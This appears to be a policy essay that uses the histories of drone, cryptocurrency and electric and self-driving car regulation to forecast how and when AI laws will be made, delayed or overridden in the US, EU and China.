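Congress has never passed a clause that generally overrides state and city drone laws. The Senate approved one in April 2016, but Congress dropped it from the act it passed that July. The FAA's small-drone rule also left the matter to be settled case by case.

Courts have decided where federal control ends. In 2017 a federal judge struck down parts of an ordinance in Newton, Massachusetts, that required drone owners to register with the city and banned low flights over private land without the landowner's permission. The ordinance also limited flights over public land, and together these flight restrictions would have prevented much of what the FAA permitted. But the judge did not find that federal law excluded all local drone rules, and in 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a Texas law restricting photography from drones. Over forty states have passed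 drone laws, mostly on subjects such as privacy, trespass, police use and flights near prisons. These laws leave the FAA's control of the airspace largely intact.

The White House's March 2026 framework for AI proposes a similar division between federal and state power. But Newton lost because its ordinance conflicted with detailed federal rules. No comparable federal rules cover the development of AI models, so a judge has much less to weigh a state AI law against. Drone history therefore suggests that lawsuits against state AI laws will be weaker until Congress or an agency makes such rules.

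### European rules

Until 2018 the EU regulated only drones heavier than 150 kilograms and left the rest to national governments. A new aviation law that year extended the EU's authority to all civil drones, and in 2019 the Commission adopted common rules that sort flights by risk. Low-risk flights need no prior approval, riskier ones usually need authorisation from a national authority, and the riskiest, such as those carrying passengers, face requirements like those for crewed aircraft.

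The EU's drone rules were due to apply from July 2020, but the EU delayed them until 31 December because of the pandemic. In 2022 it also delayed by a year, to January 2024, the rules on which drones people could use for low-risk flights, because the technical standards that manufacturers needed were late. The EU later delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties for the same reason. At the end of 2022, the drone rules would have given a forecaster better warning of this than the EU's privacy and platform laws.

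### Chinese-made drones

The Chinese company DJI makes most of the consumer drones sold in the United States. Officials feared that its drones could send sensitive data to China, and restrictions on them advanced separately from the FAA's safety rules, usually through defence bills.

The US Army told its units to stop using DJI products in August 2017. Congress barred the Defense Department from buying Chinese drones in December 2019 and extended the ban to nearly all federal agencies in December 2023. In December 2024 it gave national security officials a year to review the risks of DJI's equipment. If none of them completed a review, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have to add that equipment to a list of products that cannot get the radio approval needed for sale. On 22 December 2025, a day before the deadline, the FCC went further and listed new drone models from every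 foreign country. People could keep using drones they already owned, and shops could keep selling approved models. The FCC exempted some foreign drones the following month.

The deadline for reviewing DJI held while the FAA's slipped, most likely because Congress had specified what would happen if officials did nothing. The old restrictions continued when the FAA missed a date, whereas DJI would lose access to the market for new models if officials didn't review it within a year. Security also had powerful supporters in Congress, so the default may not be the only reason. Even so, a forecaster who sees a deadline in an AI bill should check what happens if it is missed.

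Restrictions on Chinese AI are going through the same early stages more quickly. Several governments banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot from official devices within weeks of its becoming popular in January 2025, and the US defence act passed that December required the Pentagon to remove the company's models from its systems. For drones, it took 28 months to get from the Army's ban to a defence statute. If the restrictions on Chinese AI continue on the same path, a ban on purchases across the federal government would come next, and limits on sales to the public much later. But withholding radio approval can't stop anyone from downloading a model, so limits on public access would need a different legal tool.

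### Predictions for AI

At the end of 2022, a forecaster relying on the history of drone regulation would have expected Congress to tell an existing agency to write rules for AI by a fixed date, and the agency to miss it. The forecaster would also have expected companies to need individual permission until the rules arrived. Congress set no such deadline, so there was none to miss, and OpenAI released ChatGPT without seeking approval from any American regulator because no law required it.

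The comparison works better where a licensing agency exists, and medical software is the clearest American example. The FDA must authorise many AI tools that diagnose disease before companies can sell them. In 2018 it authorised the first to detect an eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, and by 2025 it had authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them one at a time. In December 2022 Congress let manufacturers get planned changes to their devices approved in advance, without a new application for each update. As with drones, case-by-case approval came first and broader permission followed. China's checks on public chatbots also resemble drone regulation more than American AI law does.

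Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to senators in May 2023 that Congress create a licensing agency for advanced AI. The drone pattern would probably not fully apply to such an agency, because timing matters as well as the agency's powers. The FAA could prohibit commercial drones because its licensing system was decades older than the industry. A new AI agency would face companies and users who already rely on the technology, so hobby drones are the closer precedent. When the FAA tried to bring existing hobbyists under its rules, it lost in court and needed Congress to intervene. Hobbyists ended up having to pay a small fee and take an online test rather than get a pilot's licence.

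The FAA's lateness carries over better to AI, since agencies that don't issue licences can also be slow to write rules. The three finished steps since 2012 that had a deadline for a proposed or final rule were late by an average of 21 months, or 18 if the small-drone deadline is counted from when the plan was actually delivered. That is a very small sample from one unusually cautious agency. The Department of Agriculture was only about five months late with its food-labelling rule. If Congress passes an AI statute that leaves the details to an agency, a reasonable first estimate is that the rules will be five months to two years late. The duties themselves could start later still, as they did with remote identification.

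## Cryptocurrency

American financial regulators have argued for more than ten years about how to classify cryptocurrencies under the law, whereas the FAA could treat drones as aircraft from the start. A *cryptocurrency* is a digital asset that people can hold and trade without a bank, because a network of computers keeps a shared record of who owns what. The first, Bitcoin, began running on 3 January 2009. Congress passed its first law dedicated to crypto in July 2025, and it covers only *stablecoins*, tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

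| Step in the United States | Date | Months since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin starts | 3 January 2009 | – |
| Treasury guidance on money laundering | 18 March 2013 | 50.5 |
| New York's licence takes effect | 24 June 2015 | 27 |
| Securities regulator's report on tokens | 25 July 2017 | 25 |
| The exchange FTX files for bankruptcy | 11 November 2022 | 63.5 |
| GENIUS Act on stablecoins signed | 18 July 2025 | 32 |
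| Senate blocks the broader market-structure bill | 15 September 2026 | 14 |

According to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), the bill in the last row would have introduced the first crypto regulations in US history. But the first came in 2013 if agency guidance counts, or in 2025 if only federal statutes do. The regulatory lag is therefore four years, sixteen years or still running, depending on the definition.

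### Extending old law

The Treasury's anti-money-laundering unit acted first. Its 2013 guidance classified companies that exchanged virtual currency for customers as money transmitters under existing law, so they had to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions. People who only bought and spent Bitcoin had no such duties. The guidance settled the matter quickly because the old rules covered moving value from one person to another, largely regardless of the form it took.

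New York's financial regulator also relied on powers it already had. It opened an inquiry in August 2013, six months before the collapse of Mt. Gox, then the best-known Bitcoin exchange. Its final rule, nicknamed the BitLicense, required firms serving New Yorkers to get a licence, hold capital and protect customers' assets. Several exchanges left the state instead of applying.

Few states copied New York's cryptocurrency licensing rules. Louisiana passed a licensing law in 2020. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a licensing bill in September 2022 and signed a similar one from the same legislator in October 2023. The state then postponed the law's start by a year, to July 2026. Newsom later vetoed a frontier AI bill as well, before signing another one.

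The hardest question was whether a crypto token is a *security*, like a share or a bond. Companies that sell securities to the public must register the sale and disclose their finances, unless an exemption applies. To decide, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used the *Howey test*, which comes from a 1946 Supreme Court case about a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove along with contracts to tend them. Under this test, a deal is an investment contract, which is a kind of security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The orange grove deals qualified because the buyers were not farmers and expected the company to make them money.

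In July 2017 the SEC applied the test to The DAO, an investment fund run by software, and concluded that its tokens were securities. It brought no charges, but other sellers could now see how the agency would judge them. The Congressional Research Service's *SEC Issues Crypto Guidance as Congress Considers Market-Structure Legislation* (2026) describes the questions settled in the years of lawsuits that followed. Bitcoin is not a security, because its buyers don't rely on anyone's management. When a company sells new tokens and promises to use the money to build a network for them, that first sale can be a securities offering, and much of the industry accepts this.

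Judges disagreed about whether securities law applied to tokens sold on exchanges. In July 2023 one federal judge in Manhattan held that the company Ripple's sales through exchanges were not securities transactions, and another judge in the same court rejected that reasoning later that month. It was also unclear whether a token could stop being subject to securities law once its network no longer depended on its founders. An SEC official had suggested in 2018 that it could, but the staff guidance that followed listed so many factors that companies complained they could not tell whether the law applied to them.

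A second regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has treated Bitcoin as a commodity since 2015, and a court agreed in 2018. But the CFTC mainly supervises futures and other derivatives. When people buy and sell the commodity itself, it can act only against fraud and manipulation. An exchange that traded tokens other than securities therefore had no federal market supervisor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency* (2026), a council of federal financial regulators asked Congress to close this gap in October 2022, the month before FTX failed.

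Rules that rest on an agency's reading of old statutes can also change when a new president takes office. The SEC sued Coinbase, a large American exchange, in June 2023 and dropped the case in February 2025. The main regulator of national banks allowed various crypto activities in 2020, required banks to get clearance for them from November 2021, and removed that requirement in March 2025. Congress did not change the underlying statutes during this period. In March 2026 the SEC replaced its earlier staff guidance with a list of five types of crypto-asset, only one of which consists entirely of securities. The Congressional Research Service notes that a later administration could presumably reverse course again.

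Kreps (2024), in *Mapping the Regulatory Landscape for New Technologies*, uses crypto and other cases to argue that Congress rarely writes new law for a new technology because it has little expertise and few votes to gain. Regulators and courts usually stretch old statutes instead. She expects the same for AI and gives copyright as an example. That prediction has held up well. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other on whether developers may train models on copyrighted books. Both sided with the developer before them, but they disagreed about whether large numbers of competing AI-written books should count against a developer, much as the Manhattan judges had disagreed about tokens.

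Judging by crypto, Kreps is too optimistic about how well old laws work for new technologies. She is right that crypto was regulated even without statutes written for it. But companies spent eight years after the SEC's 2017 report not knowing which tokens they could legally list, and some customers lost their savings on exchanges that no federal market regulator supervised.

### FTX and the idea that disasters cause rules

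FTX was one of the world's largest crypto exchanges until November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and found that much of it was gone. Executives had used it for their own investments. Four years later, Congress still had not regulated crypto exchanges. A forecaster in November 2022 could reasonably have expected it to do so soon, because financial laws have often followed major crises, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

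Federal authorities first responded with existing law. A jury convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud within a year of the bankruptcy, and the SEC sued two other big exchanges, Binance and Coinbase, in June 2023. The collapse may even have slowed legislation in Congress. The leading Senate bill on exchanges came from Debbie Stabenow, who had negotiated the food-labelling compromise, and the Republican John Boozman. Bankman-Fried had publicly supported it, and it stalled after his downfall. In May 2024 the House passed a broader bill by 279 votes to 136, but the Senate never voted on it.

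Donald Trump promised during his 2024 campaign to make the United States the crypto capital of the world. The industry's main political fund, Fairshake, spent about $40 million in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, the crypto-sceptical chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, lost his seat. Senators introduced the GENIUS Act in February 2025, two weeks after Trump took office. According to Fintech and Digital Assets (2025), it passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30 in June and the House by 308 to 122 in July. Trump signed it with crypto executives in attendance.

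The GENIUS Act is a licensing law. *Stablecoin Legislation* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that a company needs approval from a federal or state regulator to issue payment stablecoins in the United States, and must hold at least a dollar of safe reserves for each dollar's worth of coins. An application is approved automatically if the regulator does not act on it within 120 days. Consumer Reports thought the law was too weak, and its complaints, listed by Payments Dive, include the lack of federal insurance for customers.

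The GENIUS Act would have done little to stop the collapse of FTX, which was an exchange, not a stablecoin issuer. This is better evidence against the theory that disasters lead to regulation than the 32 months between the collapse and the act. After the Wall Street crash of October 1929, Congress took 43 months to pass the Securities Act, and that also required a change of government, yet few people doubt that the crash led to the law. But the Securities Act regulated the kind of business that had failed, and much of Wall Street disliked it, whereas the GENIUS Act regulated stablecoin issuers, who supported it.

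TerraUSD is a better example for defenders of the theory. This stablecoin lacked adequate reserves and lost almost all its value in May 2022. The GENIUS Act's reserve rule forbids payment stablecoins like it. The failure probably influenced what the law required, but it happened 38 months earlier and can't explain why Congress acted in 2025. FTX may also have had some effect in California, where the governor vetoed a licensing bill before the collapse and signed a revised one afterward, although he may also have preferred the revised bill.

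The question "Will there be a law if something goes wrong?" is too broad for a forecaster. After FTX collapsed, prosecutors and agencies acted within months and a large state within a year, but Congress has yet to address the failure itself. A forecaster should separately estimate the probability of action by prosecutors, agencies, states and Congress, and the probability that a scandal discredits whichever bill the people involved were supporting.

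### The bill that followed

The CLARITY Act, the market-structure bill, would settle what the Howey test left open. It would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC, give the CFTC the larger share, and require exchanges to register. The House passed it by 294 votes to 134 on 17 July 2025, the same day as the GENIUS Act. *Trump adviser warns time running out on crypto bill* (Mueller, 2026) calls it the industry's top legislative priority. By January 2026 the industry had nearly $200 million to spend on that year's midterm elections, according to Fortune (2026).

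One dispute that delayed the bill came from the GENIUS Act, which bars stablecoin issuers from paying interest but does not clearly stop exchanges from doing so. Banks feared that customers would move their deposits to stablecoins and asked the Senate to close what they called a loophole. When a Senate draft did so in January 2026, Coinbase withdrew its support and the Banking Committee postponed its vote the same day. Coinbase backed a compromise in May, but banking groups opposed it. The committee approved the bill that month, with two Democrats voting in favor (Long, 2026). Most Democrats also wanted stricter limits on officials' crypto holdings because the president's family had crypto businesses.

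In August, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen gave the bill a 25% chance of becoming law within the next few months, according to The Block's *What's next for the Clarity Act as September brings a tough road* (2026). On 15 September, a motion to take up the bill failed by 49 votes to 50; it needed 60 to pass. In November, Democrats won both chambers. *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3* (Daodu, 2026) reports that two of the industry's allies in the House lost their seats, one of them after Fairshake spent about $1 million supporting him. The bill was still pending in mid-November and will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it. If it lapses, TD Cowen's forecast will have a Brier score of about 0.06.

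Losing a first vote is only weak evidence that a bill will fail. The GENIUS Act also lost its first Senate vote, 48 to 49 in May 2025, and became law ten weeks later. American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out* reported at the time of the vote that several Democrats still wanted to pass something similar. But the GENIUS Act's supporters had 20 months left before that Congress ended, while the CLARITY Act's had less than four, with an election in between. A forecaster looking at a blocked AI bill should check how much time Congress has left and what the opponents say they would accept.

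The industry may also need the statute less than it did. *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed* (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026) describes the CFTC as ready to advance its own crypto rules whether or not the bill passed. Rules from a friendly agency give companies much of what they want now but are less durable than a statute.

### Europe's single law

The European Commission proposed its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, or MiCA, on 24 September 2020. Facebook had announced a plan for a global stablecoin, Libra, 15 months earlier, and European governments worried that a private company would run a currency. Libra also alarmed American lawmakers, who held hearings but passed no law.

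MiCA covers most of what the GENIUS and CLARITY Acts deal with separately. Stablecoin issuers need authorisation and reserves. Sellers of most other tokens must publish a document describing them. Exchanges and firms that hold customers' crypto need a licence from one national regulator, and that licence is valid across the EU. Securities stay under the EU's existing financial laws, so the question of what counts as a security remains. MiCA also leaves out services that no person or company controls.

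Parliament and the Council agreed on the text on 30 June 2022, 21 months after the proposal. This was more than four months before FTX failed, so commentators who later praised Europe for its response to FTX were mistaken. The regulation entered into force in June 2023. Its stablecoin rules applied from June 2024 and the rest from 30 December 2024, 51 months after the proposal, but governments could let existing firms continue without a licence until July 2026.

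Europe extended its money-laundering law to crypto exchanges in 2018, five years after the US Treasury had done so by reinterpreting existing law. Europe was quicker, however, to write a new law for crypto.

### From crypto to AI

At the end of 2022, a forecaster using crypto as the analogue would have expected federal agencies and courts to apply old statutes to AI, a large state to act before Congress, and the EU to pass one broad law. All of that happened. The EU prediction deserves little credit, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act 20 months earlier. At MiCA's pace, Parliament and the Council would have agreed on the AI Act in January 2023, but they took until December. MiCA took 33 months from proposal to entry into force. Including it with the GDPR and the DSA lowers the average slightly, to 36 months.

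Like privacy law, crypto was a poor guide to how fast states would follow one another on AI, since five years passed between New York's licence and Louisiana's. In crypto, a state agency also acted on its own, so a forecaster who watches only legislatures could miss an AI rule issued by an agency.

In 2022 there was little sign that Congress would pass a narrow crypto statute before a general one. It had done little beyond adding a tax-reporting duty for crypto brokers to an infrastructure law the year before. The pattern became clear only with the GENIUS Act, two months after Congress had passed the Take It Down Act on intimate images, so forecasters could hardly have used crypto to predict the same sequence for AI. Crypto's history does support expecting the next federal AI law to be narrow as well, but the interest dispute shows that a narrow law can create a quarrel that delays the general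 one.

The lag before legislation is almost useless for forecasting AI law because it depends so much on the start date. Crypto's first dedicated federal statute came 16 and a half years after Bitcoin's start, which would put AI's in mid-2039, counting from ChatGPT's release. But it came less than 11 years after the first major stablecoin appeared in 2014, which would put AI's in 2033. Crypto still has no general statute after almost 18 years, so the lag for that kind of law is censored.

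The GENIUS Act suggests one form a federal AI law might take. Stablecoin issuers with less than $10 billion outstanding can choose a state regulator and still operate nationally, provided that a federal committee finds the state's rules "substantially similar" to the federal ones. Most of the debate about AI has been over whether Congress should suspend state laws or leave them alone. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a developer that complied with California's law, for example, might not have to comply with other states' laws.

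The strongest objection to using crypto as an analogue for AI is that the two industries wanted different things from the government. A crypto exchange risked a lawsuit for trading the wrong token, and banks avoided the business because regulators discouraged it. Like drone companies, the crypto industry needed the government to make its main activity clearly legal, through Congress or at least a friendlier SEC. AI developers did not need this, so a stalemate in Congress hurt them much less. A forecaster who assumed in 2025 that AI companies would get their federal statute soon after crypto's, because both industries were rich and had the president's support, would have overlooked this difference.

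The difference between the cryptocurrency and AI industries has narrowed. In March 2025 OpenAI sought legal certainty by asking the White House to shield developers from state AI laws and protect their ability to train on copyrighted work. That August, AI investors and executives launched a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million and some of the same backers as Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund. As states impose more duties on AI companies, the companies have more reason to want a federal law, although they mostly want it to relieve them of other laws.

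Crypto also shows the limits of industry support. Under the same Congress and president, the industry got its narrow bill but has so far failed to get its broad one. Banks, which also had money and allies, opposed the broad bill, and Democrats objected to the president's own crypto interests. Industry support should raise a forecaster's estimate for an AI bill more when the bill is narrow and no other powerful industry stands to lose from it. It should raise the estimate further when companies cannot sell a product without a change in the law, as with cars without steering wheels.

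## Electric and self-driving cars

In 1990 California became the first government to set carmakers deadlines for selling electric cars, and governments have since changed most of the deadlines they set. Self-driving cars never had such deadlines, and the main dispute over them has been whether the states or the federal government should write the rules. The history of electric cars is therefore mostly useful for forecasting whether legal deadlines will hold, and that of self-driving cars for forecasting which level of government will act.

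### California's 1990 mandate

General Motors showed a prototype electric car in January 1990. That September the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, required zero-emission cars to make up 2% of large carmakers' new sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In practice only battery cars qualified. Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) explains that the aim was to reduce smog, not greenhouse gases, and that the technology advanced more slowly than regulators had expected.

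CARB relaxed the mandate before each date arrived. In March 1996 it suspended the quotas for 1998 to 2002 and kept only the 10% quota for 2003. Until then, the market would decide how many electric cars went on sale, according to CARB's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB*. In 1998 CARB let carmakers meet up to six of the ten percentage points with very clean petrol cars. In 2000 the board voted to uphold the mandate, but CARB's *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions* reports that it was also worried about supply, demand and cost, and told staff to propose changes. After those changes, carmakers had to produce between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission cars from 2003, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026), whereas 10% of sales would have been roughly 100,000.

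Even the eased rule was too strict for some carmakers, as WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) had anticipated. General Motors and others sued, arguing that the rule regulated fuel economy, which federal law reserves to the federal government. A judge blocked the rule in June 2002. In 2003 CARB rewrote it to let carmakers build hydrogen fuel-cell cars instead, 250 by 2008 and 25,000 between 2012 and 2014, and the companies dropped their lawsuit. In 2008 CARB cut the 25,000 to 7,500.

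In a fact sheet, *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004), CARB maintained that its goal had never changed. The program's direction had stayed the same, but its numerical targets had changed. Plug-in cars, including plug-in hybrids, first passed 10% of new sales in California in 2021, 18 years after the original target date.

The mandate's system of credits outlasted its quotas. A carmaker that sells more clean cars than the rule requires can sell its surplus credits to one that sells too few. Tesla made $68 million this way in the first quarter of 2013, its first profitable quarter, when its profit was only $11 million. Several other states adopted California's rule. A forecaster in 1990 would have been right to expect a mandate to exist 30 years later, but should not have relied on any of its quotas.

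### The 2035 rule

In August 2022 CARB adopted a much stricter schedule. Zero-emission cars, including a limited share of plug-in hybrids, had to make up 35% of new cars in model year 2026 and 100% in 2035. Federal law bars states from setting their own car emission standards, but California may do so if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver. The EPA granted one in December 2024, a month before Donald Trump returned to office.

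Congress cancelled the waiver using the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets the Senate repeal a recent federal regulation by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Congress's auditors and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that a waiver was not a regulation. The Senate voted for the repeal anyway, 51 to 44, and Trump signed it on 12 June 2025. California and ten other states sued the same day. Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*, reports that Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief, and that the lawsuit was still pending in September 2026.

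In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009. Federal judge Beryl Howell blocked the attempt on 2 September. As Mindock (2026) explains in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*, the act generally covers rules but not orders, and the EPA had reclassified the waivers as rules. The decision is only modest evidence that California will win back its 2035 rule, because it was preliminary and Congress had not yet voted on those four waivers, whereas it has already repealed the waiver for the 2035 rule. The act also limits what courts can review.

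Congress acted ten years before 2035, but the first quota, 35% for 2026 models, was already close because carmakers were starting to sell those models. Daily Bruin (2025) reports a 29.1% zero-emission share in California in the third quarter of 2025. This was below the quota even though buyers were hurrying to use a federal tax credit that ended on 30 September.

### Europe's 2035 target

An EU regulation adopted in 2023 requires the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to be 100% below 2021 levels in 2035, which in effect ends the sale of new petrol and diesel cars. Germany held up the final vote until the Commission promised to find a way to allow cars that run only on carbon-neutral fuels. In spring 2025 the EU let carmakers average their emissions over 2025 to 2027, which spared some of them fines for 2025. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed lowering the 2035 target to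 90%, with carmakers offsetting the remaining 10% through low-carbon steel and sustainable fuels.

Parliament and the national governments have since moved towards looser versions of the 2035 car emissions target. On 4 November 2026 Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for a CO2 reduction target of 87.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Credits for low-carbon steel could make up another 7.5 points. Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) calls this a U-turn from 2023.

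*France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout* (Amelang, 2026) describes a reported bargain that could end a months-long deadlock between the governments. France would support looser rules for cars, and Germany would support French demands to favour European products in public subsidies and tenders. On 5 December Ireland, which chairs the Council, circulated a draft with a 90% target and extra credit for electric cars made in Europe (Income Magazine's *Statele membre UE sunt aproape de un acord privind noi norme climatice*). The new plans would also drop the duty to offset the remaining 10%, according to Euronews' *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push* (2026).

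Ireland planned to seek the governments' agreement on 9 December, and Durán (2026), in *Antes de llegar a 2035, el coche de combustión tiene otra cita*, expected another vote in Parliament that month. Parliament and the governments must then negotiate a final text, and the 100% target remains law until they adopt it. So a question on whether the EU will back a weaker target in 2026 could well resolve "yes", but the EU will almost certainly not enact one that year.

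### Why the dates move

The table lists seven schedules for cleaner cars, in the order in which governments set them.

| Schedule | Set in | Suitable cars on sale at the time? | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: 2% of sales in 1998, 10% in 2003 | 1990 | No | CARB dropped or weakened each step |
| California: 25,000 fuel-cell cars in 2012–2014 | 2003 | No | CARB cut it to 7,500 |
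| EU: average of 95 grams of CO₂ per kilometre in 2020 | 2009 | Yes | The EU gave carmakers an extra year for 5% of cars, then enforced it |
| California: rising credits for 2018–2025 | 2012 | Yes | Kept, although the EPA withdrew its permission from 2019 to 2022 |
| China: credits worth 10% of output in 2019, 12% in 2020 | 2017 | Yes | Kept, then raised |
| California: 35% of sales in 2026, 100% in 2035 | 2022 | Yes | Congress cancelled it |
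| EU: 100% lower emissions in 2035 | 2023 | Yes | Still law, with a weaker target in preparation |

Both schedules that depended on cars not yet on sale failed. Such a target is a prediction about technology. If the prediction is wrong, the regulator has to either punish the whole industry for missing the target or change the rule. The EU had a related problem with the AI Act, whose high-risk duties it postponed because the technical standards were late.

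Carmakers' costs explain more of the timing. A date ten years away costs companies little when legislators vote for it, and the companies may not yet know how much they will have to pay. When the first quota or fine approaches, they can say which models and factories it will affect and how much it will cost. This happened about two years before the 1998 quota and again around the first quota of the 2022 rule. A forecaster should therefore watch the date when someone first has to pay, which may be long before the date in the headlines.

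Changes of government matter most for rules whose schedules span several elections. Three American presidential elections fall between the adoption of California's 2035 rule and its final date, and the change of government after the first was enough to end it. Carmakers had made much the same arguments about cost under President Biden, whose EPA granted the rule's waiver.

China's credit scheme had the opposite outcome. It borrowed tradable credits from California. Each electric car can earn more than one credit, so carmakers can meet a 10% requirement with fewer than 10% electric cars. The government gave way once, delaying the start from 2018 to 2019 after carmakers objected to the draft, but then raised the requirement in steps to 38% for 2025. A separate 2020 plan aimed for electric cars and plug-in hybrids to reach about 20% of new sales by 2025, and they passed that share in 2022.

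China's schedule may have held because Chinese companies, helped by years of subsidies, were already making electric cars and batteries in large numbers, and because officials set each requirement only a few years ahead. A government that doesn't face elections doesn't seem to be necessary, since California's 2012 schedule also held, and it too began with cars that people could buy.

### A small rule about sound

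Regulators also miss deadlines, even when hardly anyone opposes the rule. Electric and hybrid cars are so quiet at low speed that blind pedestrians may not hear them. The car industry and organisations for blind people jointly supported a bill, which President Obama signed on 4 January 2011. It gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, three years to require a minimum sound. NHTSA published the final rule on 14 December 2016, 35 months late, and new electric and hybrid cars did not all have to comply until March 2021.

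The quiet-car rule's 35-month delay is longer than any of the three drone delays or the food-labelling delay, which suggests a wider range than the drone rules did for how late an agency might be in carrying out an AI statute. The average of all five delays is about 21 months, the same as for drones alone.

### Self-driving cars

Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars in June 2011, after Google lobbied for it. The law required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing and operating them. Most states neither allowed nor banned such cars at the time. Google had already tested its own on public roads in California and wanted lawmakers to confirm that the cars were legal. Florida and California passed laws in 2012, and most states have since done something similar.

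Some states still have no specific law on self-driving cars. Virginia is one, and a legislative group there recommended a pilot programme in August, according to All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026). Driverless trucks have met more resistance, including lawsuits, as Chenoweth (2026) describes in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*.

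States could move first because the US federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars, while states license drivers and set traffic rules. Driving software is part of the car but does the driver's job, so both have grounds to regulate it. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards and don't need approval before sale, so a car with ordinary controls can drive itself wherever a state allows it. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may break the federal standards. If it does, its maker needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 cars a year.

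In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. It would have raised the limit on exemptions from federal safety standards to 100,000 vehicles a year per manufacturer and stopped states from regulating the design and performance of self-driving systems. A similar Senate bill stalled because some Democrats thought its safety provisions were too weak. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona, and the Senate bill died that December. As with the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, the disaster came while Congress was considering a bill and, if anything, made it harder to pass.

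Federal reporting duties came from an agency. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance, using its existing powers to demand information from manufacturers. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day, a deadline NHTSA extended to five days in 2025. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports under the order, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. California's motor vehicle department had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

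The Trump administration has since proposed both looser and stricter federal rules. In June 2026 it proposed ending the requirement for brake pedals in highly automated cars (Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). It was also working on requirements for how the cars behave on the road, in response to mishaps (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). In a press release of 3 September, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the US Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for how competently automated vehicles drive.

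A House subcommittee advanced a new SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026 by only 12 votes to 11. The act would override state limits, according to Briceno (2026), in *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. In May, a House committee approved a narrower proposal for driverless trucks by 62 votes to 2, as part of a $580 billion transport bill, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. Manufacturers would have to show through a "safety case", a documented argument backed by evidence, that a truck drives at least as safely as a human-driven one. The bill would also turn NHTSA's crash-reporting order into a formal rule. In June, the committee responsible for cars still had no bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act.

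### Predictions for AI

A forecaster at the end of 2022 could have used the first five schedules in the table above. Governments had weakened or delayed three of them, including the two that relied on something not yet available. Five famous cases are too few for a reliable base rate, but they correctly suggested that the EU would weaken or delay the AI Act's high-risk duties, which relied on unfinished standards. Colorado's AI law, which legislators postponed once and then replaced before it took effect, resembles California's 1990 mandate.

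The comparison does not fit every AI deadline. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, and so did California's frontier AI law in January 2026. California gave developers only three months' notice, but the law mostly required things that the leading companies already did. A duty seems more likely to start on time if companies can already comply when it passes.

The 2025 repeal is also weak evidence that Congress will override state AI laws. Congress could use a simple-majority procedure because California's car rule needed federal permission. State AI laws need no such permission, so an ordinary bill to override them needs 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans also tried to pause state AI laws through the budget bill, which needed only a simple majority, but the Senate removed the pause less than three weeks after Trump signed the car repeal.

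A forecaster can learn about deadlines and reversals from electric cars, but little about governing a hazardous new capability. Governments wanted more electric cars and were trying to reduce pollution from the older technology. No regulator had to decide whether an electric car was too dangerous to release, and the quiet-car rule is the only measure here that addresses a danger from the new cars themselves.

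Self-driving cars are a closer match. In late 2022, a forecaster using their history would have expected states to legislate first and Congress to fail to agree on overriding them, and both happened. The history was less useful for predicting what the state laws would contain. Nevada gave Google a permission it had asked for, while Colorado, California and New York imposed duties on AI companies, which did not need permission to operate. The forecaster would also have expected a federal agency to order AI developers to report incidents. None has, probably because no agency has powers over general AI developers like those NHTSA has over carmakers.

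The truck bill's safety test would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Regulators can compare crashes per mile for software and human drivers, but they have no such comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened. A future AI statute could still require developers to submit a safety case, but legislators would have to set an acceptable level of risk without a human benchmark.

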